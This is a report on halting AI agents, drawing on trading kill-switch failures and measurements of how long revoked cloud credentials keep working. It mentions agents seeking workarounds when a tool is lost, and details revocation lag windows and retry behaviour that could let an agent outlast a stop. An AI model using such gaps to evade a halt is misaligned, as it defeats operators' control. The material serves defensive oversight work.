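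Drills can be automated and run often, but 59 test stops in one afternoon are not independent evidence, because they all test the relay in the condition it was in that afternoon. Similarly, one drill on a large fleet is not equivalent to thousands of drills. If all 10,000 points stop in a single drill, the upper bound on each point's failure rate is about three in 10,000. At that rate, three points would miss each stop order, on average, and only one drill in twenty would be perfect, but the firm may have happened to run that one.

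Drills are still useful because a single failed one can reveal a missing server or an expired password, and fixing such a problem is worth more than a tighter bound on stop time. But drills that begin with the stop order don't test detection or decision, which may be the longest stages.

### A worked example

In this invented example, with times chosen to be realistic, a retailer's AI agent handles refunds on 300 servers. After an update, it starts refunding customers who are not entitled to the money. A payment firm holds each refund for eight minutes before paying it.

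| Time | Event | Stage completed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent makes its first wrong refund request | None | – |
| 10:31 | An alert reaches the engineer on call | Detection | 31 minutes |
| 10:52 | A manager orders the agent stopped | Decision | 21 minutes |
| 10:56 | The last of the 300 servers stops | Propagation | 4 minutes |
| 11:04 | The payment firm pays the last wrong refund | Drain | 8 minutes |

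The stop time is 64 minutes. During the verification time that follows, the retailer watches the account for two hours and checks every refund against its own records.

The time from order to halt was 12 minutes, less than a fifth of the total. In the propagation stage, 299 of the 300 servers stopped within 15 seconds. The other had lost its connection to the control channel, so an engineer had to shut it down by hand. Drills find faults like this and engineers like to fix them, but fixing this one would save less than four minutes.

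Detection was slow because the monitor used totals for the past hour. Chen and colleagues describe a real monitor like this, which raises an alert if more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. If a five-minute window had caught the refunds at 10:06, the retailer would have saved 25 minutes. The engineer acknowledged the alert at 10:33, then spent most of the decision stage looking for a manager with the authority to stop the agent. Giving the engineer on call that authority might cut the decision stage by 16 minutes, to five. If the payment firm agreed to cancel pending refunds, the drain could fall from eight minutes to one. All four changes together would cut the stop time to about 12 minutes.

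Shortening the monitor's window is the most valuable change but also the most likely to cause trouble, because a more sensitive monitor produces more false alarms. In the Microsoft data, false alarms already made up 11.0% of monitor-detected AI incidents, compared with 3.8% for other services. If the engineer can also stop the agent without asking anyone, more of those false alarms will interrupt legitimate refunds. The retailer has to decide how many needless stops it will accept to save 41 minutes, which depends partly on how quickly the harm grows during that time.

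Shortening one stage also doesn't always shorten the whole halt. Here, each minute saved before the last server stops brings the final payment forward by a minute, because the payment firm holds every refund for the same length of time. If the firm had paid all refunds in one batch at 11:04, stopping the last server at 10:53 would not have ended the halt any sooner.

The choice of start event would matter more than any of the repairs. If the engineer declared an incident at 10:35 and nobody later entered when the wrong refunds began, a fallback like GitLab's would record 29 minutes, measured from the declaration to the last effect. That is within GitLab's 30-minute target for its median, although the agent's wrong refunds had continued for more than an hour.

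For an agent with an automatic block on suspicious actions, the timings might be reversed, with detection and decision taking milliseconds and nearly all the time spent in a supplier's queue. The retailer's order of priorities applies only to systems with timings similar to its own.

### What a published stop time should state

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, cites a statement by the chip maker NVIDIA about its Sentry hardware design. Sentry can reportedly quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary "within milliseconds". That may well be true, but the statement as cited gives no percentile or number of trials, and does not cover actions the agent had already sent elsewhere. Nobody could fairly compare it with the retailer's 64 minutes. A stop time that others can use needs six details:

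- **Scope:** the system and version, the regions, and the outside services whose queues count.
- **Start event:** the first unwanted action, the alert or the order.
- **End event:** the last effect, or whichever earlier event the operator was able to time.
- **Percentile:** the median and a high percentile, or every result if there are only a few.
- **Number of trials:** with drills and real incidents listed separately.
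- **Share of enforcement points confirmed:** as a count, because "99.99%" of 10,000 points still leaves one running.

If any point never confirms, the trial has no known end time. The operator should report the trial as incomplete, since leaving it out would make halts look faster than they are.

The invented retailer might publish this: "In 59 weekly drills, we stopped the refund agent on all 300 servers and in the payment firm's queue. The time from the stop order to the last refund paid had a median of 9 minutes and a maximum of 14. We confirmed the stop on all 300 servers in every drill." If the drills were independent and the system did not change, a reader could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 19 in 20 such stops would take no more than 14 minutes. The reader would still not know how long the agent might run before anybody gave the order.

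## What do trading failures and exchange kill switches show?

Emergency stops in financial markets are unusually well documented. Exchanges timestamp every order, the harm can be measured in money, and a regulator or court often reconstructs what happened after a large loss. Most of the delay came at a different stage in each of three well-documented failures: decision at Knight Capital, propagation in Tokyo's J-Com case, and detection at Citigroup.

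### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong. SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg.

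In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight SMARS servers in stages. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server and nobody checked the work, so on that server the flag would still start Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

The SEC gives few clock times for 1 August, but the sequence is clear:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff emails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
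- At 9:30 the market opened, and the eighth server began sending child orders without end. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order.
- Over the next 45 minutes, the technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.
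- At about 10:15, Knight stopped sending the orders.

By then SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million, an average of roughly $10 million for each minute of the failure, though the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

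The emails were a missed chance to prevent the failure, but they came before the first bad trade, so they don't count toward the stop time. Detection was quick, since senior staff saw the positions at the opening. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that disconnecting eight servers was slow once somebody ordered it. Deciding what to do therefore probably took up nearly all of the 45 minutes.

Knight's staff spent that time diagnosing the problem. The account they were watching held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where new positions came from. The monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the limits it was supposed to help enforce. Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

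Removing a new update is a reasonable first response when trouble starts just after it goes live. Knight's mistake was to remove it while SMARS was still connected, which spread the fault from one server to eight. If Knight had disconnected SMARS first, a wrong guess about the cause would only have delayed the repair.

A program could also have made the decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, a pace that would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

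### J-Com: a cancellation that did not work

On 8 December 2005, the staffing firm J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. An employee of the broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for ¥610,000 but entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each. J-Com had issued only 14,500 shares.

SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), a Japanese seminar's summary of the later appeal ruling, traces the order almost second by second. The employee sent it at 9:27:56, after pressing Enter twice to dismiss a warning about the price. A colleague noticed the mistake within a minute or so and entered a cancellation at 9:29:21. The exchange's system returned contradictory messages, that the whole order had been executed and that 1,822 shares had been sold, while the order was still executing. By 9:31:29 Mizuho had sold more J-Com shares than existed, and two minutes later it had sold three times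 as many.

The cause was a fault in the exchange's software. Under the exchange's rules, an order priced outside the day's permitted range counts as an order at the edge of that range. The software could fail to cancel such an order while matching it with buyers. The Tokyo Stock Exchange at first said that Mizuho had filled in the cancellation wrongly, but apologised for this claim four days later in *Concerning The Stock/Convertible Bond Trading System Irregularity* (2005).

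The exchange could also have ended the selling by halting all trading in J-Com. Its staff had spotted the order at about 9:28, and a halt would have taken about a minute once the group leader decided on it and phoned the executive who could approve it. But the staff assumed that Mizuho would cancel the order. They phoned the broker, giving the wrong stock code the first time, and waited. When one of them suggested a halt, others worried about denying other investors the chance to trade. At about 9:37:25 the group leader got on the phone to tell Mizuho that the exchange would stop trading, and learned that the order had just disappeared.

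Mizuho removed the erroneous order by buying the shares itself. The broker's own order limits blocked its first attempt at a large purchase, so an employee switched to a terminal without those limits, and the order disappeared at 9:37:17. Limits meant to prevent mistakes had delayed the correction, so operators should check that their limits do not also block emergency actions.

The stop time was 9 minutes and 21 seconds. Detection and decision together took 85 seconds. The remaining eight minutes or so were propagation, because the order to stop never took effect at the exchange. The loss was more than ¥40 billion.

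The case also produced a rare legal ruling on how quickly an exchange should have halted trading. Masao Yanaga (弥永, 2013), in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, explains that the Tokyo High Court found the exchange grossly negligent for not halting trading by 9:35 at the latest. About ¥15 billion of the loss came after 9:35. According to SOFTIC, the court rejected an earlier deadline of 9:28 because the staff could still reasonably expect a cancellation to work then. The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013) reported that the court upheld damages of about ¥10.7 billion, after a deduction for Mizuho's own carelessness. Yanaga doubts the deduction, since a hospital that botches a patient's treatment does not usually owe less because the patient caused the original injury.

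The court's reasoning is fair to the staff, but it shows a weakness in having two switches with two owners. The second owner tends to wait for the first switch to work. A fixed deadline would limit that wait. If the exchange had waited one minute after first calling Mizuho at 9:29:46, and then taken another minute to halt trading, the selling would have ended more than five minutes sooner.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

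A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked one figure that normally showed the basket's value, but a price feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

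At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could. Limits that traders could not override removed $248 billion of orders, and another $7 billion failed other checks. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares gradually over the rest of the day. It started at 08:56:40, and as it ran, automatic controls suspended another $163 billion.

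Within six seconds of the start, a monitoring screen showed 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on the alerts, even though it was calling around the firm to find out why the market was falling. A second team's system had filtered out most of the signs of trouble. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, that team emailed about the incident at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

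The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while checking a colleague's work, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 "after several attempts". Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million.

The stop took just under 14 minutes. It makes more sense to end detection at 09:07, when somebody who could cancel the order understood what was happening, than at six seconds, when the alerts appeared in front of a staffed desk. The covering desk did not normally watch these orders and never linked them to the falling market, so the ten minutes after the alerts should not be counted as decision time.

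| Case | Longest stage | Time before the order to stop | Time after it | Stop time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Decision | Nearly all | Not recorded, probably short | About 45 min | Over $460 million |
| J-Com | Propagation | 1 min 25 s | 7 min 56 s | 9 min 21 s | Over ¥40 billion |
| Citigroup | Detection | At least 10 min | At most 3 min 30 s | 13 min 50 s | $48 million |

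In all three cases, software produced a warning before the first bad trade. Mizuho's employee received one warning, Knight's staff received 97 and Citigroup's trader received 711. They ignored the warnings or never read them, and the only controls that helped were those that blocked orders automatically.

Citigroup's algorithm also limited the damage by selling slowly. It took nearly a third as long to stop as Knight's system but lost only about a tenth as much, even though the mistaken order was enormous. When the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the shares it had received. An operator who cannot halt a system any faster can still reduce the harm by limiting how much the system does per minute.

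### The five-second pause of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an afternoon. A fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

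Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down and trigger more of them. The pause interrupts this chain reaction by giving other traders time to send in new orders that the exchange can match against the waiting sales, according to FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with starting the rally that followed. CME has an interest in saying so, but prices did turn just afterwards, and an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after a big news event, as FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported. The recovery that day was also partial. FIA notes that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but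 far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

The pause was much faster than any of the three halts above because it needed no human decision and took effect in one place. The exchange stopped the market for everybody without having to identify whose orders were causing the trouble. But the pause did not shut down the fund manager's algorithm, which started selling again when trading resumed and continued until 2:51.

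### What each control stops and what it leaves

Markets now use several layers of control, which act at different places between a trader and a completed trade.

| Control | Who operates it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The trading firm or its broker | Orders that are too large, too frequent or oddly priced | Orders within the limits, and everything sent earlier |
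| Firm's kill function | The trading firm | Its own orders that are still waiting at exchanges | Completed trades and the positions they created |
| Exchange's kill switch | The exchange | One member's new and waiting orders | The same, plus the member's orders at other exchanges |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | The exchange, automatically | A member's waiting orders when its connection drops | Completed trades, and any faulty system that stays connected |
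| Trading halt | The exchange or a regulator | All trades in one product or a whole market | Open positions, and algorithms ready to resume |

Pre-trade limits are the only layer that can prevent the first bad trade. A limit on each order does little against a stream of small ones, so firms also need limits on the total. A limit can also cause a loss if it stops one of two linked trades and the other goes through. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same moment in May 2018. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part through. By the time they saw that the exchange had also rejected the sale, the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

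A firm's kill function cancels orders but does not necessarily stop the program that sends them. If the program keeps running, it can replace the cancelled orders immediately, so the firm also has to shut it down or block its orders from reaching the exchange. The function also depends on the exchange to carry out each cancellation, and that step failed in Tokyo.

An exchange's kill switch works even when a member has lost control of its own systems, but it covers only that exchange. Citigroup's mistaken orders reached exchanges in thirteen countries, so stopping them at the exchanges would have required many separate switches.

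Cancel-on-disconnect protects a firm whose systems have crashed and can't manage its orders. It resembles a lease, because orders stay in the market only while the firm is connected. It would have done nothing by itself at Knight, because SMARS stayed connected throughout. It would be more useful to a firm that deliberately cuts its own connection, as Knight's staff could have done.

None of these controls closes a position. By about 10:15, Knight had stopped SMARS from starting unwanted trades, but the firm still held billions of dollars of shares whose prices could move against it. Closing such positions takes further, careful trading. An AI agent's operator may face similar work after a halt, such as cancelling hotel bookings the agent had already made.

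### What the rules require

The main US rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's Knight order, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with the wrong price or size. The broker must document the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

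The rule focuses on preventing bad orders, and the SEC's description of it includes no maximum time for stopping a faulty system. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Knight had reviewed its controls and judged them adequate without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule.

European law is more explicit about stopping. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm needs an emergency control that can withdraw some or all of its waiting orders at once, at every exchange it uses. The regulation calls this kill functionality. Several of its other requirements address the failures described above:

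- The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could not quickly trace their mystery positions.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. A limit of this kind might have caught Power Peg.
- The firm must test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.
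- It must have plans for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and for managing the orders and positions that remain.

Detection is the only stage with a time limit in seconds. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. After the alert, the regulation requires only that the firm act "as soon as possible". A companion regulation sets the same five-second limit for exchanges because slower alerts would not be effective, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Citigroup's case shows that a fast alert achieves little without a fast response. Its first alerts appeared within six seconds, but the stop took almost 14 minutes.

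Firms must also test the kill function and their other controls every year, under twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Testing under heavy load makes sense, because Knight's monitoring tool slowed down under heavy trading. However, the tests must not affect live systems, so they may miss a fault that exists only there, such as a server with the wrong code. Yearly tests are also far too infrequent to put a useful statistical bound on stop times. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook lists the chapter containing these rules as last updated on 23 October 2025.

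Firms do not always follow their own rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls between 2018 and 2022. In just over a year, traders in one part of the business changed a limit on order value 985 times without the required approval. Another control suspended sales of a share when its price moved too far. The firm raised that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and did not review it for two years. Its New York desk had limited the total value of a basket since 2013. That limit would have blocked the whole $444 billion order, but the firm had not introduced it in London.

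Citigroup had also tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Each part can pass such tests while the whole fails, as with reactor tests that leave a gap between steps. The two British regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total. Citigroup's failures show that a limit can lose its value if the people it restrains can change it, or if nobody goes back to check an emergency setting. They cannot show how well the industry complies, because they come from one firm and regulators write such notices only about firms that got into trouble.

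### How far the comparison with AI goes

Trading is well suited to kill switches because an order affects the market only if it passes through an exchange or another trading venue. Every order arrives in a standard form with a price, a quantity and a direction, so software can add up a thousand orders and compare the total with a limit. Cancellations also have an agreed meaning, although the Tokyo exchange's system once processed one incorrectly.

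Each order also has a known owner. Under the European regulation, a broker that lends its exchange access to clients must give a unique code to each client and to each of that client's desks and traders. If a client passes that access on to its own customers, the broker must still be able to tell their orders apart. A similar rule for AI would let an operator trace every action by a sub-agent to the agent that started it and the customer who authorised it.

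Most AI agents have no equivalent of an exchange. One agent may send email, change software, buy goods and fill in web forms, each through a different service with a different owner. Its actions also have no common unit. An operator can easily block any payment above $10,000, but has no comparable number for the harm an email could do if it contains a customer list. The operator would need a separate rule for each tool, and many of those rules would require judgement about content.

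Financial mistakes are also easier to reverse. Mizuho could buy shares back and Knight could sell unwanted shares, though both paid heavily to do so. Exchanges can cancel trades that were clearly errors, and CME Group called for uniform standards on this after the flash crash. An operator can't reverse the leak of a database. Markets also close, and Citigroup's algorithm had a schedule that ended that day, whereas an agent may run until somebody stops it or its permissions expire.

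None of these programs acted to avoid being stopped, either. Power Peg did not search for another route to the market when staff tried to fix it, whereas an AI agent may search for a workaround when it loses a tool.

In other ways AI operators have an easier job. Many agents take seconds or minutes over each action, while SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second. A one-minute pause would have saved Knight about $10 million, but it might save a customer-service agent's operator only a few wrong refunds. Stopping a single agent also affects fewer bystanders than halting trading in a share, and concern about bystanders held back the staff in Tokyo.

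The comparison with trading algorithms therefore works best for an agent with a narrow job and a single way to act, such as a refund agent that can only send requests to one payment firm. Its requests have amounts and account numbers, so the operator can cap each refund and the hourly total, and the payment firm can block the account if the operator's own switch fails. For a general-purpose agent with a browser and a dozen credentials, a spending cap covers only part of the possible harm. Its operator can still tell the engineer on duty to disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterwards, an instruction Knight's staff lacked. But the engineer would need a complete list of the agent's connections to do this, whereas Knight had only one router to disconnect.

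## How long do revoked cloud credentials keep working?

An engineer who has no complete list of an agent's connections may still be able to revoke the credentials the agent uses to make them. The big cloud companies all offer revocation, but a revoked credential can keep working for about four seconds to as long as a day, depending on the provider and the method. In a halt, that delay is part of propagation time.

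### Why revocation takes time

A program usually signs in once with an issuer, such as Microsoft's sign-in system Entra, and receives an access token, a temporary credential that it presents to each service it uses. Many tokens are self-contained, meaning that the issuer writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it. The service checks the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the rest from the token. The security firm ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that the service never contacts the issuer, so if an administrator then disables the account, the token still passes the service's checks.

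The program also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Entra's command for revoking a user's sessions cancels only the refresh token. The program can't renew its access after that, but it can keep using its current access token for up to 90 minutes.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for such tokens, includes a way to revoke an access token, but the request goes only to the issuer. This is enough if the token is a meaningless string that each service has to look up with the issuer. Services don't look up self-contained tokens, so revoking one has no effect on access. Entra supports neither the revocation request nor the lookup. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that checking with the issuer on every request would add too much overhead at its scale.

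Caches cause a second delay, because a service that does check permissions may store the result to save time. *Regions disagree on what operations are authorized* quotes a warning in the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that a change may not be visible until the cached data times out.

The third delay arises because a large cloud company keeps copies of its permission records in many places, and a change reaches some copies later than others. Engineers call this eventual consistency. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) sent requests with a deleted key from three regions at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from Europe and 32% from South-East Asia. An agent that automatically retries a rejected request may therefore succeed on the second or third attempt.

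### One revocation, step by step

Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies services of a revocation directly. Suppose an agent is reading a mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* describes the sequence:

1. The agent's program signs in to Entra, receives an access token and presents it to Exchange.
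2. An administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens.
3. Entra sends a revocation event to Exchange.
4. The program presents its token again. The token has not expired, but Exchange now also finds the revocation event.
5. Exchange rejects the request and asks for a new token.
6. The program takes its refresh token back to Entra, which demands a fresh sign-in.

The agent can keep reading mail until Exchange processes the event. If it also has the account's password, it may be able to sign in again at the last step, so the administrator should disable the account too.

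The revocation event can also get stuck after a receiver acknowledges it but before every gateway enforces it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* with eight tool gateways, four behind each of two receivers. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a firewall rule stopped one of them from passing it to its four gateways. In each of 30 repetitions, 112 of 225 attempted calls took effect. When the researchers removed the rule, all the calls failed. A second full run on separate servers gave identical numbers. About half the calls took effect because half the gateways were cut off, so the share doesn't measure how often such faults happen.

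The researchers then ran a live agent using GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks, and revoked its access after its first tool call. With enforcement working, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault in place, it made 344 further calls. All of them got through, and 145 changed something. This agent soon stopped making calls when refused, but a more persistent one might keep trying.

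### How long each provider takes

AWS has the shortest delays. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* measured about four seconds before a deleted key, a revoked session or a policy denying all actions took effect. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* dates this discovery to 2025, and a later blog post, *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, got a consistent result. Four seconds is long enough for a program with administrator rights to interfere with the stop, so Agavriloae recommends first blocking the account with an organisation-wide policy that the account cannot change. He describes that block as immediate, but AWS's warning about delays also covers its other services, so an operator should time the block before relying on it.

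AWS also issues temporary credentials for a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited period. The credentials last one hour by default and up to 12 hours, according to the AWS Security Blog. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says nobody can revoke them before they expire. However, AWS checks their permissions at every request, so an operator can remove those permissions instead. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says removing permissions might take a few minutes.

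The AWS button for revoking a role's sessions attaches a policy that blocks all actions by sessions that began before a cut-off time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the cut-off is about 30 seconds in the future, to catch sessions that start while the policy is still spreading. An agent that can still take on the role may start a new session after the cut-off, so the operator also has to remove its permission to do so. The policy also stops every other program using the role.

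A fault in the permission system can prevent anyone from stopping an agent by revoking its access. In December 2023, changes to AWS permissions spread unusually slowly while existing credentials kept working normally, according to a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023).

Google's delays vary widely with the type of credential. Leon, who works for the security firm Aikido, deleted a standard Google API key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16, while Google's console displayed a message that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Deletion took effect in about one minute for a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model, and in about five seconds for the keys of service accounts, which programs use to sign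 in. Google can therefore revoke credentials quickly at its scale, but had not built fast revocation for the standard keys. It first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it as a top-priority bug in May 2026.

Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives two minutes as the typical time for an edit to an access policy to take effect. Removing an account from a group typically takes several minutes to take effect and can take hours. Removal is also generally slower than addition, which is a problem for an emergency stop. An operator who manages agents through groups should therefore prepare a policy that denies those agents access directly.

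Microsoft aims for Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) to respond in "near real time" but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW tested four services three times for each kind of event. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected the token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, a common interface to Microsoft's data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

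CAE also covers few services. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, only 33 supported it, and these did not include the main storage service or the vault for secret keys. A program must request a CAE token each time, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs often didn't. The listed events mostly concern user accounts, but programs commonly sign in as "service principals". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on Microsoft's community site about extending instant revocation to them.

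| What the operator does | Typical delay | Longest delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: delete a key, revoke sessions or deny all actions | About 4 s | Not reported | Measured by Agavriloae |
| AWS: change a policy | Not given | "A few minutes" | Stated by AWS |
| Entra with CAE: revoke access to SharePoint or Teams | 10–40 s | About 5 min, for accounts flagged as high-risk | Measured by ERNW |
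| Entra with CAE: revoke access to Exchange | Often minutes | About 5 min | Measured by ERNW |
| Entra with CAE: any supported service | "Near real time" | 15 min | Stated by Microsoft |
| Entra without CAE: revoke sessions | Up to 1 h | 90 min | Stated by Microsoft and ERNW |
| Entra: change a group or access policy | 2 h for some policy updates | 1 day | Stated by Microsoft |
| Google: change a policy | 2 min | 7 min or longer | Stated by Google Cloud |
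| Google: change a group | Several minutes | Hours or longer | Stated by Google Cloud |
| Google: delete a standard API key | 16 min | 23 min | Measured by Leon |
| Google: delete a newer Gemini key | About 1 min | Not reported | Measured by Leon |
| Google: delete a service account key | About 5 s | Not reported | Measured by Leon |
| OAuth: revoke a self-contained token | Depends on its lifetime | The rest of its lifetime | Follows from the design ERNW describes |

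The measured figures come from very few trials. Google's older keys were tested only ten times, so they can probably keep working for longer than the 23 minutes observed. Leon advises assuming that a deleted key works for 30 minutes. The stated figures aren't guarantees either, and two of Google's end with "or longer".

Restoring access is slow too. Microsoft says that if an administrator re-enables an Entra account right after disabling it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. A mistaken one-minute stop could therefore keep an email agent from working for more than half an hour.

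### The arithmetic of token lifetimes

If a token lasts for a time L and no service rechecks it with the issuer, a token revoked just after it was issued keeps working for almost all of L. If the operator revokes it at a random moment, every remaining lifetime between zero and L is equally likely, so the average is L/2. The average is higher if the program renews its tokens early. For example, a program that replaces each token after four-fifths of its life always holds one with between 0.2L and L remaining, which averages 0.6L.

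For a deployment with many copies, L/2 greatly underestimates the halt time, because the halt is complete only when the last token expires. If the tokens of N copies start at independent random times, the last one expires after L × N/(N + 1) on average. For 100 copies with one-hour tokens, that is 59.4 minutes.

Caches and clocks add to this. If a service stores its decision to accept a token for a time C, it may go on accepting the token for up to C after expiry. If its clock is slow by E, expiry itself comes late by E. The longest survival is therefore

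L + C + E

For an agent that makes requests constantly, the average is about L/2 + C/2 + E. The table assumes a two-minute cache and a clock that is one minute slow.

| Token lifetime | Longest survival | Average survival | Renewals a day for one token | Renewals a second for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 63 min | 32 min | 24 | 2.8 |
| 5 min | 8 min | 4.5 min | 288 | 33 |
| 1 min | 4 min | 2.5 min | 1,440 | 167 |

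Cutting a credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes takes 55 minutes off the worst-case delay but requires twelve times as many renewals. Going from five minutes to one removes only four more minutes and multiplies the renewals by five. At that point the cache and the clock cause most of the delay, so fixing them would help more.

Short-lived tokens also make agents depend more heavily on the issuer. If programs renew only at expiry, a five-minute outage at the issuer stops about 8% of agents with one-hour tokens but all of those with one-minute tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute lifetimes as one option for agents whose transactions finish quickly. It describes checking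 each token online as acceptable for most uses, despite the added delay.

With CAE, Microsoft extended the maximum token lifetime to 28 hours, reasoning that revocation events had made expiry less important. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 supported services issued such long tokens. But if an event never arrives, or nobody triggers one, a 28-hour token gives an agent more than a day of access. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting any rule for how often users must sign in.

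### Credentials that agents pass on

An agent may give a sub-agent its own credential or a narrower one derived from it. Some designs let it do this offline, so the issuer has no record of the new credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, describes revoking access down such a chain of agents as a largely unsolved problem.

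Delegation can also multiply the lifetime. Suppose each credential lasts an hour and its holder can create a new one-hour credential at any time before it expires. An agent whose credential expires at 2 p.m. could create one for a sub-agent at 1:59, and the sub-agent could create another at 2:58. If access was revoked just after 1 p.m. but no service was notified, the third credential would still work until 3:58, almost three hours later. If no credential can outlast the one used to create it, the limit is again one hour.

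The design in *Law at the Speed of AI* cancels every derived credential along with the original. However, another company's systems can keep accepting a credential until it expires if they have not received notice of the cancellation. AWS offers a more practical tool called the "source identity", a label that stays with a session when the program uses it to take on further roles, and that the program cannot change once it is set. If every sub-agent gets its access this way, an operator can write a policy that denies requests by that label, without naming each sub-agent. The policy works only where the operator has attached it.

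None of this helps with a credential that nobody has listed, such as an API key that a developer pasted into an agent's settings months ago. People often forget to revoke web certificates, which prove a website's identity. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined certificates that were still valid after the domain name had expired, and found that owners almost never revoked them. When owners did, revocation removed a median of 82 days, or 92%, of the validity left after the domain expired. Revocation therefore works well when people use it, but a forgotten credential stops working only if it expires.

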